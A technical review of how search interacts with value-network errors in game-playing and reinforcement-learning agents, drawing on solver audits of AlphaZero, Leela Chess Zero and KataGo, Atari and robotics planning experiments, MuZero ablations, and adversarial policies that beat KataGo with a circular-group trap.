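| Game | Positions | Average squared error | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 → 1.20 (-55%) | 1.41 → 0.33 (-76%) |
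| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 → 1.29 (-45%) | 0.98 → 0.43 (-56%) |

These reductions probably overstate the benefit. Grupen and colleagues selected the positions because standard AlphaZero misjudged them, so a different network would tend to do better on them even without improved training. In 4×4 tic-tac-toe, however, three separately trained AlphaZero networks all misjudged the selected positions, so bad luck in one training run can't fully explain the errors. This result also confirms that networks trained the same way can share errors.

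### Wrong labels from self-play

Self-play can give the value head wrong training labels, because a player in a lost position sometimes wins after an opponent's mistake. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, counted how often this happens. In 60 games of Connect Four between copies of a trained AlphaZero, the player to move was losing under perfect play in 814 positions, and went on to win from 117 of them (14%). Those 117 positions would be labelled as wins if used for training. In Chomp, a game in which players take bites from a rectangular grid and the one who takes the poisoned corner loses, the player to move won from 3% of lost positions on a 9×10 board and 4% on a 10×11 board.

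In Connect Four, 78.5% of the program's moves matched the solver's choice. Each of the 60 games had at least one mismatch, and the first came around the second move on average. In 56 positions reached by random moves, the match rate was 59%. These figures overstate the program's errors because the solver picks the fastest win or the slowest loss, so a slower win counts as a mismatch. In Chomp, any winning move counted as correct. The program found a winning move in 61% of the positions that had one on the 9×10 board, and in 47% on the 10×11 board.

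*The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* tests a way to train values without using game results as labels. The method, AVI, is simpler than AlphaZero because it has no policy head and does no tree search in training. Its target for each position is the value of the best move, based on the network's own scores for the positions one move ahead. The paper compares AVI with AlphaZero on Connect Four and 7×7 Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of the board, using the same amount of training data and the same number of network updates for both. AlphaZero's values became more accurate as its training searches grew from 32 to 512 simulations, but they remained less accurate than AVI's.

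The labels may not have caused the difference between AVI and AlphaZero. AVI also played 30% of its training moves at random, which exposed it to more unusual positions, and many of the test positions came from random play. AlphaZero's values also partly estimate the result of its own play instead of perfect play.

A further experiment shows that the difference in values affects decisions. The researchers kept AlphaZero's policy head, search and number of simulations, and replaced only its value network with AVI's. They played complete games against a perfect opponent and counted how often the program got a worse result than the opening allowed. The replacement lowered this error rate at every search budget in both games. Much of AlphaZero's value error therefore differed between the available moves, and it still affected play after the search had averaged it.

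### Leela Chess Zero and endgame tablebases

Chess tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, kings included. Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. They tested it on nine types of ending with three or four pieces, in every position where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Haque (2021), in a thesis with the same title, added a sample of 830,716 positions with queen and rook against queen.

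The table gives the percentage of positions where the program makes a mistake. Without search, the program plays the policy head's most probable move. The weak network is an early snapshot from the same training run as the strong one.

| Simulations | Weak network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.99 | 0.231 | 1.857 |
| 400 | 0.83 | 0.0035 | 0.086 |
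| 800 | 0.56 | 0.0012 | 0.052 |
| 1,600 | 0.39 | 0.0004 | 0.028 |

With the strong network, the policy head alone made 47,581 mistakes in 20.6 million four-piece positions, while a search of 1,600 simulations made 89. This is some of the clearest evidence that search can correct a flawed network's mistakes. Training also mattered, since the strong network without search made fewer mistakes than the weak one with 1,600 simulations.

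Haque and colleagues also grouped the positions by decision depth, which is the number of plies to checkmate in a won position, or to the slowest checkmate after a losing move in a drawn one. The policy head made more mistakes at depths with few positions, even when checkmate was close. This fits the finding that networks do worst on rare positions, although they counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games. With 400 simulations, the pattern disappeared. In the ending of queen against rook, for example, the only remaining mistakes were at high decision depths, where a search is less likely to reach checkmate.

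The audit's case studies show how the value head can decide the outcome, though the audit did not measure value error across the whole dataset. In each of these four positions, one of the two moves shown wins and the other only draws. The numbers after each move are its prior and the value head's score.

| Ending | Winning move | Drawing move | Choice after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | Qg1: 0.097, 0.35 | Qa1: 0.107, 0.01 | Right after a few simulations |
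| Pawn against rook | Kd3: 0.284, 0.85 | Kc3: 0.323, 0.91 | Wrong until about 12,000 |
| Queen against queen | Kb5: 0.073, 0.27 | Kd6: 0.070, 0.28 | Wrong at 400, right at 800 |
| Pawn against pawn | d4: 0.356, 0.11 | Kb3: 0.348, 0.15 | Wrong until about 2,700 |

In the first position, the policy head prefers a wrong move, but the value head is correct and the search finds the right one. In the last two, the policy head prefers the right move, but the search switches to a wrong one. The pawn-against-rook position also shows how slowly averages and visit counts react. The winning move's average value caught up after about 6,000 simulations, but the program took roughly another 6,000 to switch to it.

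The pawn-against-pawn ending is an example of a shared error. After d4, both sides promote their pawns to queens, and White wins Black's queen with a series of checks. The value head gives the positions along this line scores close to a draw until the last check, 15 plies from the root, where its score jumps to 0.99. At about 2,200 simulations, enough visits reach the correctly scored positions to raise the average for d4 sharply.

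Search took much longer to recover in one position with queen and rook against queen. The policy head chose a winning move, and so did the search for its first 36 simulations. From the 37th to the 80,187th, the search chose moves that only draw, and then it returned to a winning move. Haque describes this as local pathology. A researcher who tested only budgets between 400 and 1,600 simulations would have seen the search fail every time.

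### KataGo in solved Go endgames

Go has no tablebases, but Martin Müller's solver can find perfect play in some endgames. It identifies stones that can't be captured, uses them to divide the rest of the board into independent regions, and searches each region separately. It then combines the results to find a winning move, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long.

Husna and Müller tested KataGo on 22 difficult problems from Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe's book *Mathematical Go*, each of which White can win by half a point. They also tested it on modified versions of the problems with clearly separated regions, 126 positions from perfect play in some of the modified versions, and 371 positions from simplified versions of one problem. The table shows the average percentage of correct moves over five runs, where any winning move counts as correct.

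| Positions | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 40.0 | 43.6 | 58.2 | 73.6 |
| Modified problems | 35.5 | 40.9 | 61.8 | 77.3 |
| Perfect play | 78.4 | 84.0 | 94.3 | 98.3 |
| Simplified problem | 95.8 | 97.4 | 99.6 | 99.7 |

A small search helped in every case. Husna and Müller then repeatedly doubled the search budget, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network generally kept improving but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse.

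The decline is weak evidence of lookahead pathology. With 22 problems, one changed answer moves the success rate by 4.5 percentage points, and *Analyzing KataGo* (Husna, 2024) reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs.

In one original problem, K1 is the only winning move, but KataGo never chose it, even in runs of more than 200,000 visits. Its estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move tracked, including K1. After 25,600 visits, nearly all further visits went to F11, a losing move that had started with a low prior. In a modified problem with 29 separate regions, KataGo chose a winning move, P9, at about 1,600 visits but switched to the losing move C5 in longer searches.

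Husna and Müller tracked four statistics in these searches: visits, estimated chance of winning, average value (KataGo's "utility") and the lower confidence bound. This bound is an average minus a margin for uncertainty that shrinks with more visits, and a program can use it to avoid moves that look good on little evidence. They did not test which statistic gives the best final choice across the dataset. In the problem with 29 regions, choosing by a different statistic would not have helped in the longest searches. C5 had the most visits and the highest average value, D11 had a higher estimated chance of winning than C5, and both moves lose. The lower confidence bounds of all the moves were nearly equal. A confidence bound also can't correct an error shared by all the evaluations, because its margin reflects how much they vary, and a shared error adds no variation.

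Husna and Müller found that KataGo had trouble with long corridors, narrow open areas where several moves are worth almost the same. It often chose to capture a stone instead, even though the capture was worth slightly less. A misjudged corridor is a likely source of shared error because it stays on the board until someone plays there. In Leela's chess endings, a capture or checkmate eventually exposed the mistake. But a half-point win in Go can depend on small differences across many regions, which may not become clear until much later.

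Small errors also add up over a game. On the positions from perfect play, the strong network with 100 visits found a winning move 98.3% of the time. In complete games against the solver from 120 of these positions, KataGo kept the win in only 109, or 90.8%. (The thesis gives the budget for these games as 100 visits per move, the paper as 500.)

### From endgames to middle games

These audits can't cover most of a normal game of chess, Go or shogi, because no human or computer knows perfect play in the openings and middle games (University of Alberta slides, 2024).

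Chess endings probably make search look more effective than it is earlier in the game. In an ending, a search of a few hundred simulations can often reach checkmate or a clearly decided position, while in a middle game it relies almost entirely on estimates. With 1,600 simulations, Leela's error rate rose from 0.0004% with four pieces to 0.028% with five, more than a sixtyfold increase. However, Haque tested only one five-piece ending and chose it for its difficulty.

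Other features of the tests make the networks look worse than they would in normal play. Tablebase tests weight all legal positions equally, including many that competent players would never reach. The Go problems are deliberately difficult and are decided by half a point, so a misjudgement that would not matter in most games can turn a win into a loss.

Counting only changed results also treats all mistakes alike and ignores differences between winning moves. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the chess tests to Stockfish and also measured how much value the wrong moves lost on average. In Go positions where the solver could identify the move that improves the position most, Husna and Müller checked whether KataGo found it. On the positions from the simplified problem, the strong network with 100 visits always found a winning move but found the best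 one only 74% of the time. Training a program mainly to win does little to make it distinguish between two winning moves, but the difference could matter if its score estimate is wrong.

The choice of test positions can matter as much as the choice of game. Kong and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero whose policy head also learned from the solver's moves. On the 10×11 Chomp board, it played all 60 of its test games without a mistake, but it chose correctly in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves. Checking only the program's own games would have missed these errors, and a hostile opponent might steer it into such positions.

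## Experiments that add search to a fixed evaluator

Most games and control problems have no solver, so researchers can't check each move against a correct answer. They can still compare the scores of the same trained network with and without search. Search usually makes board game programs far stronger, but in video games and simulated robotics it has sometimes made a good agent much worse, even with a perfect model of the environment.

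### Large gains in board games

In tests by Silver and colleagues, search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from 3,055 to 5,185. The network alone was rated slightly below AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which beat the European champion in 2015 using search on 176 graphics processors. With search on a single machine, AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports a recent comparison that used a much smaller network, with 6.3 million parameters. At each search budget, the program played 100 games against each of two versions of Stockfish 13 with fixed search limits. The table gives the rating based on games against the more evenly matched version.

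| Visits per move | Rating | Gain per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 41 |

The first 100 visits raised the program's rating about as much as the next 99,900. The program was still improving at 100,000 visits, although its training searches never used more than 800. The exact gains are uncertain because the ratings measured against the two opponents sometimes differed (2,328 and 2,456 at 100 visits, for example). As with AlphaGo Zero, the player without search used only the policy head.

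Search can also help a network trained without it. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 9×9 Go networks trained with KLENT, a method that uses tree search only at test time, and found that they played better as the number of simulations rose from zero.

Even a poor evaluator can support good decisions if every simulated game is played to its end. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), a backgammon study that Tesauro and Galperin carried out in the 1990s, tested three weak networks. For each candidate move, the program used one of these networks to play many games to the end with fresh dice rolls, then chose the move with the best average result. On 800 test positions, this cut the average loss per move by a factor of about four or more. One of the weak networks then did about as well as Tesauro's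 TD-Gammon with one-ply lookahead. The network's errors could cause bad moves in the simulated games, but the final scores were exact.

More accurate values can also replace much of the search. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, a player that looked only one move ahead using values from approximate value iteration (AVI) was competitive with AlphaZero running 512 simulations. The AVI player needed at most 7 network evaluations per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex. Across game trees of different shapes, AVI's values were more accurate than AlphaZero's, but its decisions were only slightly better on deep, narrow trees, where AlphaZero's search could make up for its less accurate values.

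### Exhaustive lookahead in Atari games

Hallak and colleagues tested search on pretrained networks. They downloaded Atari agents with superhuman scores that had been trained with Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on 50 million frames of play. They then ran the exhaustive search described earlier up to four actions ahead in the game emulator, which provided the exact states and rewards.

Hallak and colleagues found that adding search to agents with fixed value estimates often lowered their scores, sometimes to the level of random play. Scores fell most with a single step of lookahead. The largest drop was in the Atari game Frostbite, which they attribute to its 18 actions, since the highest of many noisy value estimates is more inflated than the highest of a few.

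If training has succeeded, a one-step search should hardly change how the agent plays. Like Q-learning, Rainbow trains its estimate Q(s,a) towards the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′), and one-step search ranks actions by that target. If the difference between the estimate and the target, called the Bellman error, were zero for every action, the agent would play the same way with or without search.

In one example of this failure, from the game Breakout, the ball was falling and the agent had to move its paddle left to keep the ball in play. The network's direct estimates ranked "left" highest. But when the search scored the states one step later, the state after "left" had the lowest value, so the search moved the paddle right. Hallak and colleagues argue that this low score was accurate, because the agent was about to lose the game, and that the other states were overrated. The trained agent nearly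 always moves left in such situations, so the network had rarely encountered the states after other actions and gave them values closer to those of an ordinary position.

The agent and its one-step search chose the same action in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. Random choice would have matched the agent more often, in 25% of states in Breakout, which has four actions, and 5.6% in Frostbite, which has 18.

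Agreement can fall below chance when the agent's own action has the most accurate score. Suppose four actions are equally good, the agent's action has an exact score, and the other three scores are independently too high or too low with equal probability. The search keeps the agent's action only if all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. With 17 alternatives, the probability is less than one in 100,000. Real actions are not equally good, but their values may often differ only slightly because each action lasts only four frames.

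Hallak and colleagues conclude that the cause is distribution shift. The value network learned from states that the trained agent visits, but the search applied it to many others. As evidence, they report that the average Bellman error was 1.5 times lower for the agent's own action than for the alternatives in Breakout, and two times lower in Frostbite. This evidence is indirect because a Bellman error compares two outputs of the same network, and both could be wrong.

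They also trained DQN agents from scratch with search, so that the network could learn about the states that the search leads to. Without any correction for overestimation, agents with four steps of lookahead outscored those with one step in all five games after two days of training. In Asteroids, for example, the score rose from 2,093 to 17,929. Adding a step did not always raise the score. In Breakout, agents with one, two, three and four steps scored 385, 581, 420 and 620. The result fits the distribution-shift explanation, although training with search also changes many other things, including which states the agent explores.

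### Correcting the search with Bellman errors

The bias-gap formula in the section on overrated moves gives the extra inflation of actions that the trained agent would not choose. To use it, a program needs the size of the network's errors. Hallak and colleagues estimate this from the Bellman error δ, treating the direct estimate and the one-step estimate as two samples of the same quantity. Two samples that differ by δ have an estimated variance of δ²/2, so δ/√2 replaces σ in the formula. The bias gap becomes

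√(log A) (δ_e√d − δ_o√(d − 1)) − (δ_e − δ_o)/√8,

where δ_o is the Bellman error of the agent's own action and δ_e is the average for the other actions. As before, A is the number of actions, d is the search depth, and the penalty for every action except the agent's own is γ^d times the gap.

With δ_o = 0.2, δ_e = 0.3, γ = 0.99 and two steps of lookahead, the penalty is 0.22 for four actions and 0.34 for 18. The search therefore replaces the agent's action only if another action's estimated value is higher by more than the penalty. The penalty is larger in states where the network's estimates for unfamiliar actions are less consistent.

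In the Atari tests, the corrected search outscored the original agents even with one step of lookahead, and its scores rose with each additional step. With four steps, it often more than doubled the agent's score, and in BeamRider the score was about five times higher. It beat the uncorrected search at every depth in every game except Asteroids, where both did equally well.

These gains probably overstate what the formula alone can do, because Hallak and colleagues also scaled the penalty by a constant and tried several values. A very large constant would make the search always choose the agent's own action, so tuning can prevent most of the harm even if the formula is wrong. Tuning can't explain why scores rose far above the original agent's, though. The search must have found better actions, so the same value network was useful for lookahead once the search penalized unfamiliar actions.

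### One planner, two agents

When search fails in robotics, the usual explanation is an imperfect model of the environment. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by adding the same planner to two agents with similar models. TD-MPC2 normally chooses its actions by planning. MR.Q also learns to predict the next state, but only to help its networks learn useful features, and it chooses its actions with a policy network.

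The planner generates sequences of three actions, some at random and some from the policy network. Each sequence gets the score

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q,

where the rewards r come from the learned model and Q is the value network's estimate for the state at the end. The planner then generates new sequences based on the best ones, repeats this several times, picks one of the high-scoring sequences, and carries out its first action.

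Chang and colleagues compared the agents on 12 simulated robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and five from the Gym collection. Planning lowered MR.Q's score on all 12 Control Suite tasks and four of the Gym tasks. It raised TD-MPC2's score on 11 of the Control Suite tasks but only one of the Gym tasks.

Model accuracy doesn't explain this difference. MR.Q's model predicted the next states more accurately than TD-MPC2's on 13 of the 17 tasks, and the scores its planner used were closer to the true values on 11 of the 17. On a task where a simulated humanoid has to stand up and stay upright, the average error of these scores was 4 for MR.Q and 41 for TD-MPC2, yet planning lowered MR.Q's performance by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234.

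An average error, however, omits what matters most for planning: whether the estimates are too high or too low, and how large the errors are for the sequences the planner chooses. A value network can be accurate on average and still badly overrate a few sequences.

The next table gives average scores on four groups of tasks. HumanoidBench tasks use a simulated humanoid, with or without detailed hands. Gym scores are relative to an older algorithm, TD3, and the other scores are in thousands of points. MRS.Q is a modified version of MR.Q with planning.

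| Agent | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Planning cut MR.Q's score on Gym by more than half and made little difference on HumanoidBench without hands. On HumanoidBench with hands, it raised the score from 0.31 to 0.38, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. MR.Q's own policy did worst on this benchmark, which may have left the planner more room to improve.

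### How planning inflated the learned values

Unlike the Atari experiment, this one did not keep the value network fixed. MR.Q with planning also used the planner to act during training, so the search affected the data the network learned from. Chang and colleagues argue that this created a mismatch between the value targets and the training data. The target for a state's value is r + γQ(s′,π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action the policy network would take next, but the planner chose the actions in the training data.

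An agent that acts with its policy network tends to correct its own overestimates. When the value network overrates the action π(s′), the agent takes that action, receives less than expected, and lowers the estimate. If a planner chooses a different action, the agent may never discover the error, but the inflated value still enters the targets for earlier states. Using the planner's action in the targets as well would remove this mismatch, but it would require a search for every training example, or 256 searches per update with the default settings.

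Chang and colleagues measured the overestimation by comparing the learned values with the returns the agents obtained. MR.Q with planning overestimated its returns on nearly every task. It overestimated least on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot and the only one where planning helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimation was high on all five tasks where planning hurt it.

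This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because the value network learns the value of the policy network's actions, whereas the comparison uses the planner's returns. If the planner performs worse than the policy network for any reason, even a perfectly accurate value network will seem to overestimate. A better test of the explanation is to reduce the overestimation and then measure performance.

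### The minimum of ten value networks

MRS.Q trains ten value networks and uses their lowest estimate in both the training targets and the planner's scores. If the networks' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54σ below the true value, so the reduction grows with the networks' disagreement. For example, if σ is 0.05 for familiar actions and 0.2 for unfamiliar ones, the average reductions are 0.08 and 0.31. Hallak and colleagues' penalty has a similar effect but uses the Bellman error instead of disagreement between networks. As with double Q-learning, errors that all the networks share remain.

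The table gives the change in MRS.Q's average score when Chang and colleagues altered this part of the method.

| Change | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two value networks | -0.63 | -0.04 | -0.18 | -0.40 |
| Five value networks | -0.37 | 0.00 | -0.02 | -0.13 |
| Twenty value networks | -0.05 | -0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Minimum of two networks picked at random | -0.49 | +0.01 | -0.05 | -0.19 |
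| Average instead of minimum in the planner | -0.33 | -0.02 | -0.04 | -0.19 |

The benefit levels off at around ten networks. Independent errors would produce a similar pattern, since the average reduction grows from 0.56σ with two networks to 1.16σ with five and 1.54σ with ten, but only to 1.87σ with twenty. The last row is the most relevant to search: training still used the minimum, but the planner used the average of the ten estimates, and scores on Gym and on HumanoidBench with hands fell considerably. Pessimism therefore matters when the program compares possible actions as well as when it learns their values.

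The same change helped TD-MPC2, which normally has five value networks. When it used the minimum of ten networks' estimates, it gained 0.11 on HumanoidBench with hands and 0.02 to 0.07 on the other benchmarks, although the Gym gain was within the margin of error.

Some of the other differences between MRS.Q and MR.Q also matter. MRS.Q adds no random noise to its actions, gives more weight to predicting when an episode will end, and encodes states differently. Going back to MR.Q's encoding lowered the average Gym score by 0.28, with a wide margin of error, but raised the score on HumanoidBench with hands by 0.10. With only two value networks, MRS.Q would score about 0.18 on that benchmark, compared with 0.38 for MR.Q with plain planning, so the other changes seem to rely on the larger set of networks.

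MRS.Q is clearly better than MR.Q without search on only two of the four benchmarks, both from HumanoidBench. Their intervals overlap on Gym, and MRS.Q is slightly worse on the Control Suite. The remedy removed most of the harm from planning on all four benchmarks, but MRS.Q requires much more computation than MR.Q.

Other researchers have instead reduced the mismatch by training the policy network to imitate the planner. MRS.Q outscored three such methods on every benchmark except the Control Suite, where two of them did better. Chang and colleagues suggest that imitation is difficult because the planner's choices change much faster during training than the policy network's.

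### A search that fails with perfect values

Chang and colleagues also describe a simple problem in which search fails even though the model and the values are perfect. A row of states leads to a reward. In each state, one of A actions moves the agent forward, and the others lead to a dead end worth zero. A planner samples m random sequences of n actions and picks the sequence whose final state has the highest value.

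Only one of the Aⁿ possible sequences avoids the dead end, so the chance that the planner finds it is

1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)^m.

With ten actions to choose from at each step and 1,000 sampled sequences, the chance that at least one sequence contains no wrong action is 63% for sequences of three actions and one in ten million for sequences of ten. Looking further ahead makes the planner worse because it uses the value network only at the end of each sequence, after a single wrong action has made the value zero. An agent that looked one step ahead and chose the action with the highest value would never make a mistake.

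AlphaZero's search wouldn't fail this way. It evaluates each new state as it descends the tree, so with perfect values and equal priors it would find the right first action within about ten visits and then favour it. Chang and colleagues' example supports searching step by step or sampling from a good policy, but gives no reason to expect tree search to fail.

### What carries over to PUCT

The Atari search by Hallak and colleagues visited every line and kept the highest score, while the robotics planner by Chang and colleagues sampled whole sequences of actions. Neither used PUCT with mean backup, and in both, one overrated state could decide the action. AlphaZero's averaging and policy priors weaken this effect, so we can't use the size of the losses in these experiments to estimate AlphaZero's.

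Their explanation could still apply, since a value network is likely to be less accurate in unfamiliar states whatever kind of search reaches them. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) came close to testing this directly in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They replaced the usual tree search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn and ignores the policy head. Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even when the real simulator replaced the learned model. With MuZero's usual search and the simulator, performance generally improved with more simulations.

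One example, from the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, also separates the effect of averaging from that of the policy head. Sokoban has five actions, so after five steps of breadth-first search each action has one evaluation, and its average and maximum are the same. Choosing the action with the highest value was much worse than following the policy head. Mean backup can't prevent this kind of failure when each action has only one evaluation.

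He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, found that averaging over many simulations did not prevent MuZero's tree search from performing poorly without the policy head's priors. They trained MuZero on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), Lunar Lander and Breakout, then ran the search with the policy head's priors and with equal priors. With equal priors, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked to some extent, but far less well than the same search with a perfect model.

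He and colleagues compared the rewards predicted by MuZero's model with the real ones for every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole, they also confirmed that searches guided by the policy head followed sequences with smaller errors than searches with equal priors did. So besides saving time, the policy head keeps the search in the part of the tree where the model is more accurate.

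The drawback of this protection is that the search can't reliably recognise a policy much better than the current one. He et al. used models from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies, and found large errors in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. Even with the policy head's priors, planning did only modestly better than the policy head alone in those two tasks, and it never did better in Breakout.

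He and colleagues ran planning experiments that concern errors in the learned model more than errors in the value network. They isolated the model by replacing the leaf evaluations with random rollouts inside it. Hamrick and colleagues' test with the real simulator is better evidence that value errors alone can cause the same problem.

### Switching off MuZero's search

Hamrick and colleagues also measured how much search contributes at different stages, using eight tasks that included Atari games, robot control, Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They scaled scores so that an untrained policy gets 0 and the full MuZero gets 100. A version that used only one-step lookahead in training and no search when acting had a median score of 46.7. Using the full search throughout training raised the median to 90.3, even with the policy head acting alone at test time, and search at test time added the remaining 9.7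 points.

In a separate test of fully trained agents, turning off the search lowered the score by only 7.4 points. Only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which a two-part pendulum must swing upright, benefited strongly from search at test time. With 625 simulations, far more than in training, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the standard search. In most of these tasks, the policy head had apparently learned most of what the search could contribute. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the same happened in Atari, where MuZero already played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy head.

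They had attributed the lack of further gains in Atari to an inaccurate model, but Hamrick and colleagues' simulator results support this only in part. With the real simulator, the median score no longer fell at 625 simulations but was only about two points above the baseline. Ms. Pacman was an exception. Its score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search information that a player doesn't have, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

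Search helped somewhat more when the test differed from training. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. When the agents searched with the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply. When they searched with the simulator, scores rose more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but levelled off well below those of an agent trained on the test mazes. These scores also began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Because the simulator was exact, Hamrick and colleagues attribute this decline to errors in the value and policy heads.

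The PUCT formula suggests one reason why the policy head protects a long search less well than a short one. With MuZero's published constants, an untried action with a prior of 1% has a bonus of 0.09 after 50 visits and 0.78 after 3,125, while the search rescales all values to between 0 and 1. A long search therefore tries actions that the trained agent almost never takes, and the network's scores are least reliable for the states that follow. The bonus grows in a similar way in chess, but the program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* was still improving at 100,000 visits. Reaching unfamiliar positions therefore makes a search harmful only if the network overrates them and deeper search fails to reveal the mistake.

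## Opponents trained to exploit Go programs

An opponent can learn to steer a game into positions that a network overrates. Self-play tends to miss such positions because both players use the same network. If the network wrongly scores a group of stones as safe, its owner doesn't defend it and the other player doesn't attack it. The group survives, so the game's result matches the score and training doesn't correct the mistake. An adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one fixed program, has its own network and gains from every mistake its opponent makes.

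An adversarial policy's results give a lower bound on a program's exploitability, which is how much better an ideally adapted opponent would do against the program than against a perfect player. Ordinary matches don't measure exploitability, so a program's rating can rise while it remains easy to exploit.

### Training the attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022, which stayed fixed throughout. Their attacker could run the network on any position but had no access to its weights. The training resembles AlphaZero's, except that the attacker plays against KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own turns. When the attacker's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move, it samples the move from KataGo's policy head. This treats KataGo as a player without search, so the prediction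 gets less accurate as KataGo's search budget grows. Wang and colleagues also tried running KataGo's full search at these positions, which is accurate but multiplies the computation by KataGo's search budget.

The attacker's network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against the full-strength program. Wang and colleagues therefore had it play early, weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones, and finally the 2022 network with a search budget that rose in steps to 131,072 visits. Training took about a million games and 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker's network is small, with 6 blocks of layers compared with KataGo's 40, and it uses 600 search visits per move.

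An earlier attacker, trained only against KataGo without search, won 99.9% of its games by getting KataGo to pass too soon. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the attacker was ahead at that point under the scoring rules for computer Go. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games. This is close to the largest value error possible. The attack still stopped working when KataGo searched 32 visits per move, probably because the game ends one move after the mistake, so even a short search reaches the true result.

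Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker against this version. The attacker found a weakness that search corrects much more slowly.

### The circular group

The new attacker places a few stones in one part of the board, where they look dead. KataGo surrounds them with a ring of its own stones. The attacker slowly surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties (the empty points next to it) and captures all of it, which decides the game. In one game Wang and colleagues analysed, the attacker started the inner group on move 20, began to surround the ring at about move 74 and made the capture unavoidable on move 189. Until then, KataGo was far ahead and could have saved the ring with a simple move. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found it.

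The table gives the attacker's results against the 2022 network without the passing rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games each, the last two rates have wide 95% confidence intervals, about 69% to 91% and 58% to 84%. KataGo ran these searches on 10 and 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to make it weaker than a single thread with the same number of visits. Even so, the searches used far more than the roughly 128 visits per move at which Wang and colleagues estimate that this network surpasses the best human players. A search of 10 million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

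The attacker is a weak player. A Go novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. It used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves, but Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much. It beats KataGo by exploiting one kind of mistake that human beginners don't make.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, each with 100,000 visits per move. The expert also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that other people ran on the server. Wang and colleagues note that Timbers and colleagues used a similar training method to win 65% of games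 against a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits.

### Why averaging keeps the error

In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowered the estimate only one move before the capture. Even with thousands of visits per move, search didn't correct the mistake in time for KataGo to defend the ring.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the ring itself causes the misjudgement. They took positions with a ring and changed the colour of one or two stones, which broke the ring without changing the best moves or the status of any group. Many KataGo networks scored the two versions very differently.

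Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found a small position in which more search corrects the error. Black is winning on an 11×11 board, but with 512 visits of search, a program they had trained gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they broke the ring of stones by changing one of them, the program gave White only 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, its estimate for White in the original position fell to 6.5%, correctly favoring Black.

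One would expect these measurements from a shared error, since the ring stays on the board in nearly every continuation until the attacker captures it. The score changes only in lines that reach the capture or come close enough for the network to detect it.

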